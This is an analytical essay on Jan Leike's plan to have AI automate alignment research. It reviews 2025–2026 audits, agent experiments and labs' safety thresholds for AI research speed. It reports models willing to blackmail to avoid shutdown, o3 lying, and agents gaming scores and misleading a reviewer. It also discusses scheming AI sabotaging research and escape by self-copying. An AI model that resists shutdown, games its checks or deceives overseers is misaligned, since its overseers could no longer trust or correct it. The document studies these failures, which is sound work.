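Even 1,000 researcher-years a week equals the labour of 52,000 people working full time. Figures in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) suggest that around 600 people worked full time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2025, so the plan would multiply the field's labour by almost 90.

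Leike also argued that automation would help alignment more than capability research, because so few people worked on alignment. Whether it would depends on how a company divides its AI labour. Suppose a company has 950 capability researchers and 50 alignment researchers, and adds AI labour equal to 10,000 more researchers. If it divides this labour in the same proportion as its staff, both groups have 11 times as much labour. If it gives 20% to alignment, the share of its computing power that OpenAI had promised to alignment, then alignment has 41 times as much and capability research about nine times.

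OpenAI doesn't seem to have kept the promise. Leike resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken second place to products, and the company dissolved the team within days. A 2024 post by Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, included in the archive *Jan Leike*, quotes a complaint that the team hadn't received even "a fraction of that amount".

In 2023 Leike gave some version of the plan an 85% chance of working eventually, up from about 60% a year earlier. Traders on a play-money prediction market put the chance at 15%, but they were betting on whether the team would succeed within four years.

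### The argument in steps

After moving to Anthropic, Leike returned to the argument in his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, whose subtitle adds that it increasingly looks solvable. The version below combines the essay with what he had told Filan about the last step.

1. Existing methods can align existing models, whose work people can still read and judge.
2. People don't need to align a superintelligence themselves. They need a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and so well aligned that they trust it with this research more than they trust themselves.
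3. They can check such a system, because alignment research is their own field and they will understand what a human-level researcher is doing.
4. If people are able to work out how to align superintelligence, an AI researcher as good as they are can work it out too.
5. The automated researcher therefore takes over the problem. It starts by aligning a better version of itself, which aligns the next version, until one of them can align a superintelligence.

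The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, defends something close to step 4. He argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that building an AI that matches the best human alignment researchers can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So people who could build an aligned superintelligence could also build the AI researcher, and with its help they might succeed where they would have failed alone. He accepts that they might fail with or without that help, but automated research could still produce evidence of the danger and so help persuade people not to build superintelligence.

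But step 4 doesn't cover how long the work would take. If people could solve a problem in 30 years, an equally good AI can solve it too, but running more copies of the AI won't shorten a series of experiments that have to be done one after another.

Step 3 has a similar gap, because people may be able to check any single piece of work without being able to check all of it. If each researcher-year produces two papers, 1,000 researcher-years a week would produce 2,000 papers, and each person on a team of 50 would have to check 40 papers a week. Leike told Filan that people couldn't look at everything such a workforce did and would miss important mistakes. They would need AI to help with the checking as well.

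Leike described one way to test whether a model's critiques are honest. Researchers take a good answer and plant a subtle flaw in it. They train one copy of the model to tell flawed answers from sound ones, which shows how many flaws the model can detect. Then they ask the ordinary version for a critique and count how often it mentions the flaw. If it mentions far fewer flaws than it can detect, it is withholding problems from the people who rely on it. Filan worried that training might produce critiques that merely sound right to people, and that each round would make this worse. Leike agreed this was a serious concern and wanted to measure it, for example by deliberately training a deceptive model and seeing how easily it got past the checks.

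### What Anthropic's audits found in 2025

Leike's optimism in 2026 comes largely from evidence for step 1. Early in 2025 he had been nervous enough to write an internal memo at Anthropic. Developers had begun to rely much more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. Of the resulting models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 lied often, and most were willing to blackmail people to avoid a shutdown.

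Anthropic's best overall measure of alignment is now an automated audit. An AI auditor receives a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant for the dark web, and tries to get the model to misbehave. A separate model judges what happened. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic released in May. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. Fairly simple additions to the training data reduced agentic misalignment, which includes blackmail, to almost zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

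A model might pass an audit because it recognizes the test. Leike reports that Anthropic found and removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognize tests, and that the final model recognized tests less often and misbehaved less. If it had behaved well mostly because it recognized tests, its behaviour should have got worse. The result is useful evidence against that explanation, though other changes in training may have contributed to the improvement.

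One reader asked whether Anthropic was only treating symptoms. Leike answered that he would be sceptical too if he had only the audits, but that other tests, studies of the models' internals and daily use by millions of people all support the same conclusion. He added that researchers had to push models hard to make them misaligned, and could then train the misalignment away.

Leike admits that all this is alignment in "easy mode", because people can still understand what the models produce. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that good behaviour in limited assistant roles is very little evidence about more capable systems that work more independently. Herd's objection is a serious problem for step 5, where each system has to align a more capable one. It matters less for step 2 if, as Leike expects, the first automated researchers are only modestly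 more capable than the models Anthropic has audited.

The audits also give a rough idea of how long a correction takes. Anthropic released Opus 4 on May 22 and Sonnet 4.5 on September 29, 130 days later. At an acceleration factor of 10, Anthropic would have to make the same improvement in 13 days to keep up.

### Gradual steps and little time

Leike expects the automated alignment researcher to come from many small improvements to existing models, in "a transition that looks pretty continuous". He concludes that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of the Anthropic alignment team's research code and doing most of the team's reading of test transcripts. It could also run standard experiments mostly on its own.

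Near the end of the essay, he writes that recursive self-improvement has begun. He says capabilities might improve much more rapidly as AI does more of the research, "and so we might not have much time" to work out how to align superintelligence.

The two statements are consistent, because small steps can follow each other quickly. Jacob Pfau, who works on scalable oversight at Resolution, has likewise argued that an AI able to modify itself needn't suddenly leap ahead, since it would still have to search for changes that help. He adds that his argument doesn't cover accelerating progress from automated researchers.

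The comfort Leike takes from continuity doesn't apply once AI sets the pace of research. In 2025 people still set the pace, so developers had time to improve their safeguards between models. When AI sets it, AI will also have to do most of the work on safeguards, so developers must already be able to trust it, and they may have little time to try it out first. Leike acknowledged in 2022 that a system able to speed up alignment research might be very similar to one that speeds up AI progress even more, because most day-to-day alignment work is ordinary machine learning.

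Leike sees one source of delay in large training runs, which usually take a few months. He told Filan that developers can use the current automated researcher in the meantime. If it does 1,000 researcher-years of work a week, a three-month run would give them 13,000 researcher-years of alignment work. But if each experiment takes a week, they could do only 13 experiments in sequence.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, AI was still far from this kind of output. In an informal poll, the company's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If they were right, AI made each remaining person 11 to 33% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in 2026, which is much larger even if they exaggerated it.

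By September 2026 some of Leike's colleagues sounded less hopeful. Evan Hubinger, who also leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). He also said that recursive self-improvement is happening faster than the company had thought (quoted in Singh, *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, 2026). Leike would agree that nobody has a method yet, since he wants AI to find one. But if Hubinger is right about the pace, the AI will have less time to find it.

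### Research that experiments can settle, and research that they can't

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up progress in capabilities. In the other, people use capable AI safely to get better at handling later systems. He is most afraid that the first loop will take off while the second still depends on slow, scarce human researchers. Unless alignment turns out to need little work, or developers hold back, those researchers will run out of time.

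The speed of the safety loop depends on how well people can judge the research it produces. They can judge some research, including much capability research, by a number such as a test score. In ordinary science they can run experiments, test predictions or check proofs. For what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, they have to rely mainly on thinking about the question, as in philosophy or speculation about the distant future, and people have been much less successful at reaching agreement that way.

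A lot of alignment research is ordinary science. For example, researchers can plant sabotage and test whether a monitor catches it. Whether the result applies to a system far more intelligent than its testers is partly a conceptual question. Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first and use it to improve the ways of judging everything else, including scalable oversight and methods for detecting AI that schemes against its developers. He doesn't know how much AI assistance can improve people's ability to judge research, and he finds it hard to imagine that it would enable average online crowdworkers to judge new work in string theory.

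Leike takes some comfort that other fields have the same problem. If companies can't judge expert work by AI, they will also find it harder to automate capability research, and they have strong commercial reasons to solve the problem. But AI might automate capability research well before the rest of science, in which case the solution would come after much of the time for alignment had passed.

Anthropic has already run into this difficulty. Leike writes that its researchers focused their scalable oversight work on fuzzy tasks for a good part of 2025 and made little progress. They don't really know why, but their best guess is that reasoning doesn't help on the fuzzy tasks for which they have reliable answers, so their techniques have nothing to improve.

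Leike doesn't think this has to stop the plan, because researchers have found ways to measure progress in many parts of alignment. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how AI agents reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour that public tests already measure. In other parts of alignment, people could write down criteria for good work and refine them until they are hard to cheat. They could also let AI try many ideas, including ones an experienced researcher would reject, and keep those that work. Leike also says that decisions that need research taste take up very little of his team's time.

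Those decisions would matter more after automation. Suppose they take 5% of the time today. If AI did everything else instantly, research could go at most 20 times faster. But people also have to judge what the AI has done, and if that takes another 15% of the original time, research could go at most 5 times faster. At an acceleration factor of 10, this is the case in which developers manage two corrections instead of four. Letting AI try more ideas also gives people more results to judge, which would lower the limit further.

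### Preparing before the time runs short

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, thinks a period of three months to three years might largely decide how AI turns out for humanity. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), he argues that waiting for that period and then asking an AI to "solve alignment" would be a bad plan. Nobody would know whether to trust the AI, and the request is far too vague. People who hadn't worked out in advance what a good answer looks like might not recognize one.

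Leike distinguishes between having AI carry out a procedure that people designed and having it come up with the research itself. In 2025 he thought models could already do much of the first kind of work, but he was much more sceptical about the second. As an example of the first kind, a company could build an automatic system for attacking its own safeguards, and write tests of whether a new model hides its abilities or secretly cooperates with other models. When a new model passes the tests, the company uses it in the system, and the attacks improve immediately.

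Such preparation matters more when research is fast, because the same delay in putting a new model to work on safety means more lost research. Hobbhahn also wants researchers to write up well-defined projects that they can later hand to AI, and to look for safety methods on which a company could usefully spend $1 billion of computing power.

Some of the work has to start early because AI won't speed it up much. Improving physical security and changing how a company's staff behave can each take months or years. Safety teams also have to win support for their share of computing power, as the Superalignment team found. Hobbhahn expects better AI to make most of today's preparations obsolete, but he would still consider them worthwhile if they let each AI system immediately help with the safety of the next one.

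### Mistakes that all the copies share

Pfau is optimistic that AI can speed up alignment research soon, but in a comment on Leike's essay he raised a problem that better average research taste wouldn't solve. Scientists don't need perfect judgement, he wrote, because different groups make different mistakes and criticize each other. If one model or a few closely related models do most of the work, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and nobody independent will notice. As with Bowman's checks, adding more copies with the same weakness would help very little. Leike suggests that models replicate their most interesting results, which would catch accidental errors but not those that every copy makes.

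Second, Pfau argued that people can't check only the fuzzy judgements, because they can't separate them from the rest of the work. A model that writes code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns are worth reporting, so it could make a subtle mistake at any step. Third, he argued that models may get worse at these judgements. Today's models can learn from human examples of a clear chart or a well-explained proof. As models move beyond what people can do, they will have fewer such examples and depend more on people's preferences between answers, which are a weaker guide.

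Leike agreed that shared errors were a worry. He expected a period in which AI does more and more of the research while people still evaluate the important results, and he thought these people could use what they found to instruct the models to avoid their common mistakes. He thought most of the small judgements don't matter much, though he called performance on fuzzy tasks one of the plan's biggest weaknesses. On the third point, he replied that a human-level researcher doesn't have to go far beyond human examples, so Anthropic can collect data from its own alignment researchers and leave the problem of going further to the automated researcher.

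Pfau answered that the models might become too good in ways people can't follow. An AI that does many papers' worth of research in a week would develop a sense of what is worth pursuing, as experienced scientists do, and might be unable to explain it. People would then have to let that sense guide the research or give up much of the speed.

Leike's reply works best for mistakes people would recognize once they looked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a fuller version of the objection, focused on mistakes people wouldn't recognize. Human approval doesn't show that an answer is right on the tasks that are hardest to supervise, yet AI has to do those tasks well the first time. The remaining options are to train it on easier tasks and predict how it will do on harder ones, or to improve supervision, perhaps by splitting a task into parts people can judge. If both fail,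 a company could release a misaligned system because its safety research contained a consistent error, even though no AI had tried to deceive anyone.

Human scientists can also build on an error for a long time. Transformer cites a prominent 2006 paper on Alzheimer's disease that contained clear evidence of fraud but influenced the field for nearly 20 years. Pfau may therefore have too much faith in independent groups, but the example strengthens his worry about speed. If human scientists can take that long to find an error, automated researchers may produce a great deal of work based on one in a few months, before anyone notices.

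### Whether one system can be safe enough and capable enough

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Links For February 2026* (2026), called Leike's approach the best hope but doubted two of its assumptions: that current alignment is deep rather than shallow, and that there is a "golden middle" in which AI is simple enough to align fully and intelligent enough to do useful research on superintelligence.

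Filan had raised a similar doubt with Leike in 2023. He said a good alignment researcher has to be creative, plan ahead and understand how AI systems go wrong, and an AI with those abilities already sounds dangerous. Leike answered that only experience will show which abilities come first. He said developers can measure how well a model can deceive people or escape by copying itself elsewhere, and compare this with how much it helps with alignment research. He also thought they could give it small, separate tasks that don't require long-term goals. Filan found this hard to reconcile with automating 99.9% of the research, since someone has to decide what the whole effort needs.

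Carlsmith argues that an AI that could escape human control could probably also do alignment research as well as the best people, so developers will probably have AI that is good enough at this research for at least a while before they lose control. They may not be able to get it to do the work safely, though, because a scheming AI could sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas.

The golden middle is a range of capability, so faster progress shortens the time AI spends in it. A developer could stay there longer by delaying its next model. Leike pointed out in 2023 that an automated alignment researcher doesn't have to compete in the market, so a company can accept a less capable one if it is safer. That makes it easier for the company to stop at a suitable model, but it doesn't prevent rivals from continuing to more capable ones.

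Shared errors also become more dangerous in a faster takeoff, because Leike relies on a period in which people still evaluate the important results, and that period would be shorter. Slow progress on fuzzy tasks becomes more dangerous too, because safety research falls further behind when everything else moves faster. Speed matters less if current alignment is shallow, since the plan then rests on a false assumption at any pace, though a slower takeoff would give people more chances to find out. More time also won't help if human-level research can't solve the problem even in principle.

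Time pressure also affects whether a company stops when it should. Leike told Filan that he worried more about a system that is probably fine than about one that everyone agrees is misaligned, because the company wouldn't release the second. In the case he feared, a few experts are still concerned and each week of delay costs a billion dollars. The experts ask for another week, their tests are inconclusive, and they ask again. He thought the solution was to get very good at measuring alignment before a company faces that choice.

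## What automated alignment researchers did in the 2026 experiments

Leike's plan depends on AI being able to do alignment research, and until 2026 there was little direct evidence that it could. Since then, several groups have given research problems to AI agents, which are models that can write code, run experiments and work for days without help. The agents did best when they had an automatic score to improve.

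### A weak teacher and a strong student

To study how people might supervise AI that knows more than they do, researchers can have a weak model teach a stronger one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6.

The student model had to pick which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. A teacher model about an eighth of its size supplied the training labels, some of which were wrong. A student that only copies its teacher can't outperform it, but a good training method helps the student use its existing knowledge to avoid repeating the teacher's mistakes.

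The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers. The floor is the teacher's own score, and the ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct labels:

gap recovered = (student's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

If the floor is 60 and the ceiling is 80, a student that recovers 23% of the gap scores 64.6, and one that recovers 97% scores 79.4.

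Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23%. The agents recovered 97% in five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The agents saved little calendar time. Together they worked more than twice the 336 hours that two people would have in a week if they never slept. Nobody knows how long the researchers would have needed to reach 97%, so the experiment doesn't provide a value for s, the speed-up of the correction cycle. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. That would require running most of the experiments at the same time, but these agents learned from one another's results as they worked.

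Each agent proposed its own ideas, tested them, and posted its findings to a shared forum. The agents did much better when each started from a different hint, even a vague one. Without hints they soon settled on a few similar ideas, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers had. A fixed workflow made the results worse because it made agents run full experiments before they had done a quick test of whether an idea's assumptions held.

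People still chose the problem, the models, the data and how to score the results. They also had to disqualify some results because agents had cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. An agent could find the correct label by changing a single answer, resubmitting its predictions and checking whether the score rose. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. When the researchers closed one loophole, the agents found others.

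The agents' methods carried over unevenly to new problems. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. Another recovered 75% on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's real training system, the score rose by half a point, which could easily be due to chance. They tested only one idea in one simple form, so a better attempt might succeed.

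A method that works for only one model is less of a problem if agents can quickly find a new method for the next model. But in these experiments, each training run took less than two hours because the models were small. The same search on a frontier model would be far slower and more expensive.

### Ten failures that already had tests

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) moved from this stand-in for alignment to misbehaviour that models actually show. The paper used ten failures with public tests, and small open models that did badly on those tests.

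This time the ceiling was a perfect score. For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five tests at once, and the overall result was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap they closed, so uneven progress lowers the result. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests but only 10% on a third gets an overall result of 40%, and one that closes nothing on the third gets zero.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
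|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flaw in how a task is scored | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request disguised by a trick | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
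| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without signalling what it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

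Five agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read a shared survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of results, then chose a method. It had to describe the method in a short paper before it saw any result, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. After another copy of Claude checked the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate system scored the result. The agent could not use test data or train the model on a stronger model's answers.

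For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The method for deception worked on a model 4.5 times larger, and the other methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also tested the trained models with Petri, an automated audit of the kind Leike relies on, in conversations of up to five turns. The models behaved better for almost every failure.

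The check for side effects was less convincing. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. Yet scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, and for five of them they fell by 9.5 to 12 points. These methods passed because the tests were too small to distinguish a drop of that size from chance. A company might well refuse to release a model that got so much worse at following instructions.

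A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, a lower rate than the April study might suggest. Most of these cases were agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight attempts, agents tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan, and none of those attempts reached the top three. However, the monitor could read the agents' reasoning, and Chen and colleagues say the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

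Chen and colleagues gave another version of the paper a more accurate title, which limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures and drops the word "reliably".

### The comparison with 28 researchers

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop a method, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

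Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat the human and agent results as directly comparable. The human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and kept the best. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. That can easily happen on a first try, because a method scores zero overall if it fails to improve on even one test.

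Picking the best of many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score would typically be about 13 points too high.

A chart in Anthropic's summary makes the agents' advantage over the human researchers look larger than it was. It shows the agents closing 85% of the gap for deception and the researchers closing 20%, but the agents' figure is the average of their best results in several runs, while the researchers' figure is the average of six human ideas. According to the same summary, Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

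The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers. Even if a researcher with 150 attempts would have matched the agents, few safety teams could pay for that many.

Starting from a human idea didn't help either. Thirty runs that began with a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty that didn't. But all the agents read the same literature and could abandon the idea they were given, so this doesn't show that they could do without human ideas. They were mostly refining what people had already invented. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

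### Aligning a slightly stronger model

Leike's plan eventually requires each AI system to align a more capable one. As an early test, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten failures in an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

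The student, Opus 4.8, was only slightly stronger than its teacher, Sonnet 5. They score 158 and 156 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. At the recent rate of about 14 points a year, a two-point gap is about 52 days of progress, or about five days if progress were 10 times faster. An agent that can do this work in two and a half days would be fast enough if the gap between teacher and student stayed this small.

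The result is promising but easy to overstate. The unfinished model had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was working directly to improve results on the kind of audit used for the final score. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive the long reinforcement learning that makes models more capable, and Leike blamed that training for much of the misbehaviour in early 2025.

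### The same model without a score

Claude Opus 4.8 did far worse when it had to answer an open research question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took one question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made public. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and those researchers could judge the agents' work in detail.

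One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the input to a model for tabular data has changed too much for the model to be reliable. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running Claude, and further credits for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed 12 collaborators beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the original researchers rejected both resulting papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

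The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the researchers' own first approaches, but dropped them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and spent the rest of its time arguing that no method of the kind it had tried could work. One reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

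More feedback didn't help much. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a new approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Newer models may do better. The team repeated the second experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which made most of the same mistakes, but they couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited that model's abilities in AI research.

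Even so, the contrast with the August study is informative, because both used Opus 4.8. When the agents had an automatic score showing whether an idea had worked, they could try 150 ideas and keep the best. Without one, they had to decide for themselves whether a failed test meant they should abandon the idea or design a better test.

The AI reviewers consistently advised against accepting the papers, so developers might eventually use such reviews to score open-ended research and train better agents. But because both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether the reviewers recognize good work or reject everything.

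### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test of how well models decide what to try next in research. The company looked through real work sessions from January to March for moments when a researcher was about to take an unhelpful detour. It showed models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the tested model's next step or the researcher's was better.

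Anthropic deliberately chose 129 moments when the person was going wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested a better next step than the person's in 51% of them, and the newer Claude Mythos Preview did so in 64%. In another 127 moments, when the person's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

How often the model's suggestion is better overall depends on how often researchers make weak decisions. If one in ten of their decisions is weak and the rest are strong, the model's suggestion is better about 24% of the time (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%). It would be better more than half the time only if more than about 68% of the researchers' decisions were weak. The 64% therefore doesn't show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. A model could still give a useful second opinion, since researchers may not realize when they are about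 to waste a day.

The improvement from 51% to 64% between models is stronger evidence, because both were tested on the same moments. Anthropic doesn't report whether the models also improved on the strong moments.

### Many more agents, but few new ideas

In an experiment in the autumn of 2026, agents chose their own questions on a much larger scale. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, 936 agents each led a study over 12 weeks. People set broad themes, including training language models and understanding what happens inside them. The agents chose hypotheses and experiments, criticized each other's plans and publicly retracted mistakes.

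A Russian report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), gives scores from a blind comparison of 202 of these studies with recent papers by people. The agents' studies averaged 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour, compared with 7.00 for the human papers, but scored slightly lower for novelty, at 7.05 compared with 7.45. Times Higher Education reports that 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, but only 20% of the agents' studies did. Left to themselves, the agents mostly tested small variations of existing benchmarks on small models.

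The scores for rigour may be unreliable because both judges were AI systems. The experiment showed that AI reviewers who only read a paper missed flaws that were found when someone ran its code. In the experiment's final week, one laboratory started a journal whose AI reviewers reran papers' experiments. If agents can do this reliably, they could catch many ordinary mistakes without taking up people's time.

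Human ideas may matter most for creating the tests that automated research needs. *Aligning Autoresearch* (late October 2026) studied how agents create benchmarks and found that people still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. In the August study, too, people had chosen and validated every test before the agents began. *Aligning Autoresearch* also found that current agents aren't good enough at locating where cheating has inflated the score of a piece of research.

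### How much of a correction agents can speed up

For a known failure with good tests, agents may already be able to find a remedy in days. How much this shortens the correction cycle depends on how long the other steps take. Suppose the search for a remedy takes 60% of a six-month cycle and agents reduce it to 60 hours. Noticing the failure, building a test for it and deciding whether the remedy is good enough still take 73 days, so the whole cycle takes about 75 days. At an acceleration factor of 10, two years of progress take place in 73 days, so developers can't quite complete one correction in that time. If the search originally took 90% of the cycle, the whole cycle shrinks to about 21 days and they can complete three.

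Agents given a clear score to improve can also speed up capability research. *Athanor* (2026) describes a system of the same name in which four agents trained a small language model. In 104 hours and for about $12,000, they raised the model's average score on six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the score of the version its developer had released. Like the agents in the August study, they mostly combined known methods. Safety research gains on capability research only if people can produce trustworthy alignment tests about as quickly as they produce other tests.

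That is difficult because some failures are too new or too rare to have a test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that even correct results can mislead if they rest on the same assumptions and people treat them as independent evidence. In the August study, Claude models did the research, checked the code and conducted the audits. The unseen tests and the larger models provide some protection against a shared mistake, but they would not reveal a kind of misbehaviour that no test covered.

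Chen and colleagues also expect progress to slow as agents move on to harder failures. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about 30 minutes of training. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and developers may need many such runs to measure them reliably. If each trial took three days, an agent could complete only 24 in sequence during those 73 days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

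## Safety thresholds that measure the speed of AI research

If AI may soon speed up capability research more than alignment research, developers need a way to notice when this begins. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a public safety policy that sets out dangerous capability levels and what the company will do when a model reaches them. Most of these levels concern weapons or hacking, but each policy also has a threshold for AI research that is based at least partly on how fast AI is improving.

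### What the three policies require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets its threshold at the point where AI compresses two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers of the February 2026 version noticed that this could also mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it means the pace of progress in overall AI capabilities. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of aims for security, alignment and other safeguards. The analysis adds that Anthropic no longer promises to pause, though it can still choose to.

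Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't deploy a model with a High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches a Critical capability, OpenAI must also reduce the risk during development, whether or not it plans a release. A critic on LessWrong quotes the Critical threshold for self-improvement in *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. The threshold is either an AI agent that is superhuman as a research scientist or a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that such a step took about 20 weeks in 2024.

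Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, also has one threshold for speed and another for ability. A model reaches the speed threshold when Google has used it to accelerate AI development and progress is substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the ability threshold when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

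| Threshold | What must happen | Baseline | How long it must last | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI doubles the pace of AI progress | 2018 to 2024 | Long enough to fit two years of progress into one | Work on the relevant goals in the safety roadmap |
| OpenAI, ability | An AI agent is a superhuman research scientist | Human scientists | No minimum | Safeguards during development |
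| OpenAI, speed | A generation of progress takes a fifth of the time | 2024 | "Several months" | Safeguards during development |
| Google, speed | Use of AI makes progress "substantially" faster | "Historical rates" | No stated period | A safety case before release or high-risk internal use; security level 3 |
| Google, ability | AI can do all the work of any team improving AI | Google's own teams and their costs | No minimum | A safety case before release or high-risk internal use; security level 4 |

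The research organization RAND defined the security levels, which describe how well a company protects its model weights. Level 3 includes measures to stop any one person from accessing the weights alone, and level 4 adds more isolation for the weights and more secure data centres. Google recommends level 4 for the whole industry and thinks it would do little good if only one company adopted it.

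If a company's progress became three times faster, it would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's speed threshold, and it could argue either way about Google's. Even a company that agreed it had crossed a threshold might continue its research. Google requires a safety case for release and for high-risk internal use, which may well include using the model as a researcher, but it explicitly doesn't require one for further development.

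The thresholds also measure only a, the acceleration of AI research, and not s, the speed-up of the correction cycle, though both determine how many mistakes developers have time to correct. In the earlier example, developers have time for four corrections at today's pace. If research becomes 1.8 times faster and correction doesn't speed up, they have time for only about two, even though no company has reached a doubling. If both become three times faster, they still have time for all four, even though Anthropic has crossed its threshold.

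### What the companies have measured

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. In its summary of the model's safety tests, Anthropic (2026) reports no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI. The company also considers whether a model could replace its research staff. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a test built from engineering problems that the staff had already solved, but Anthropic thinks a model able to replace them would score 85%. The company says METR's outside testing was consistent with its conclusion. It had reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July.

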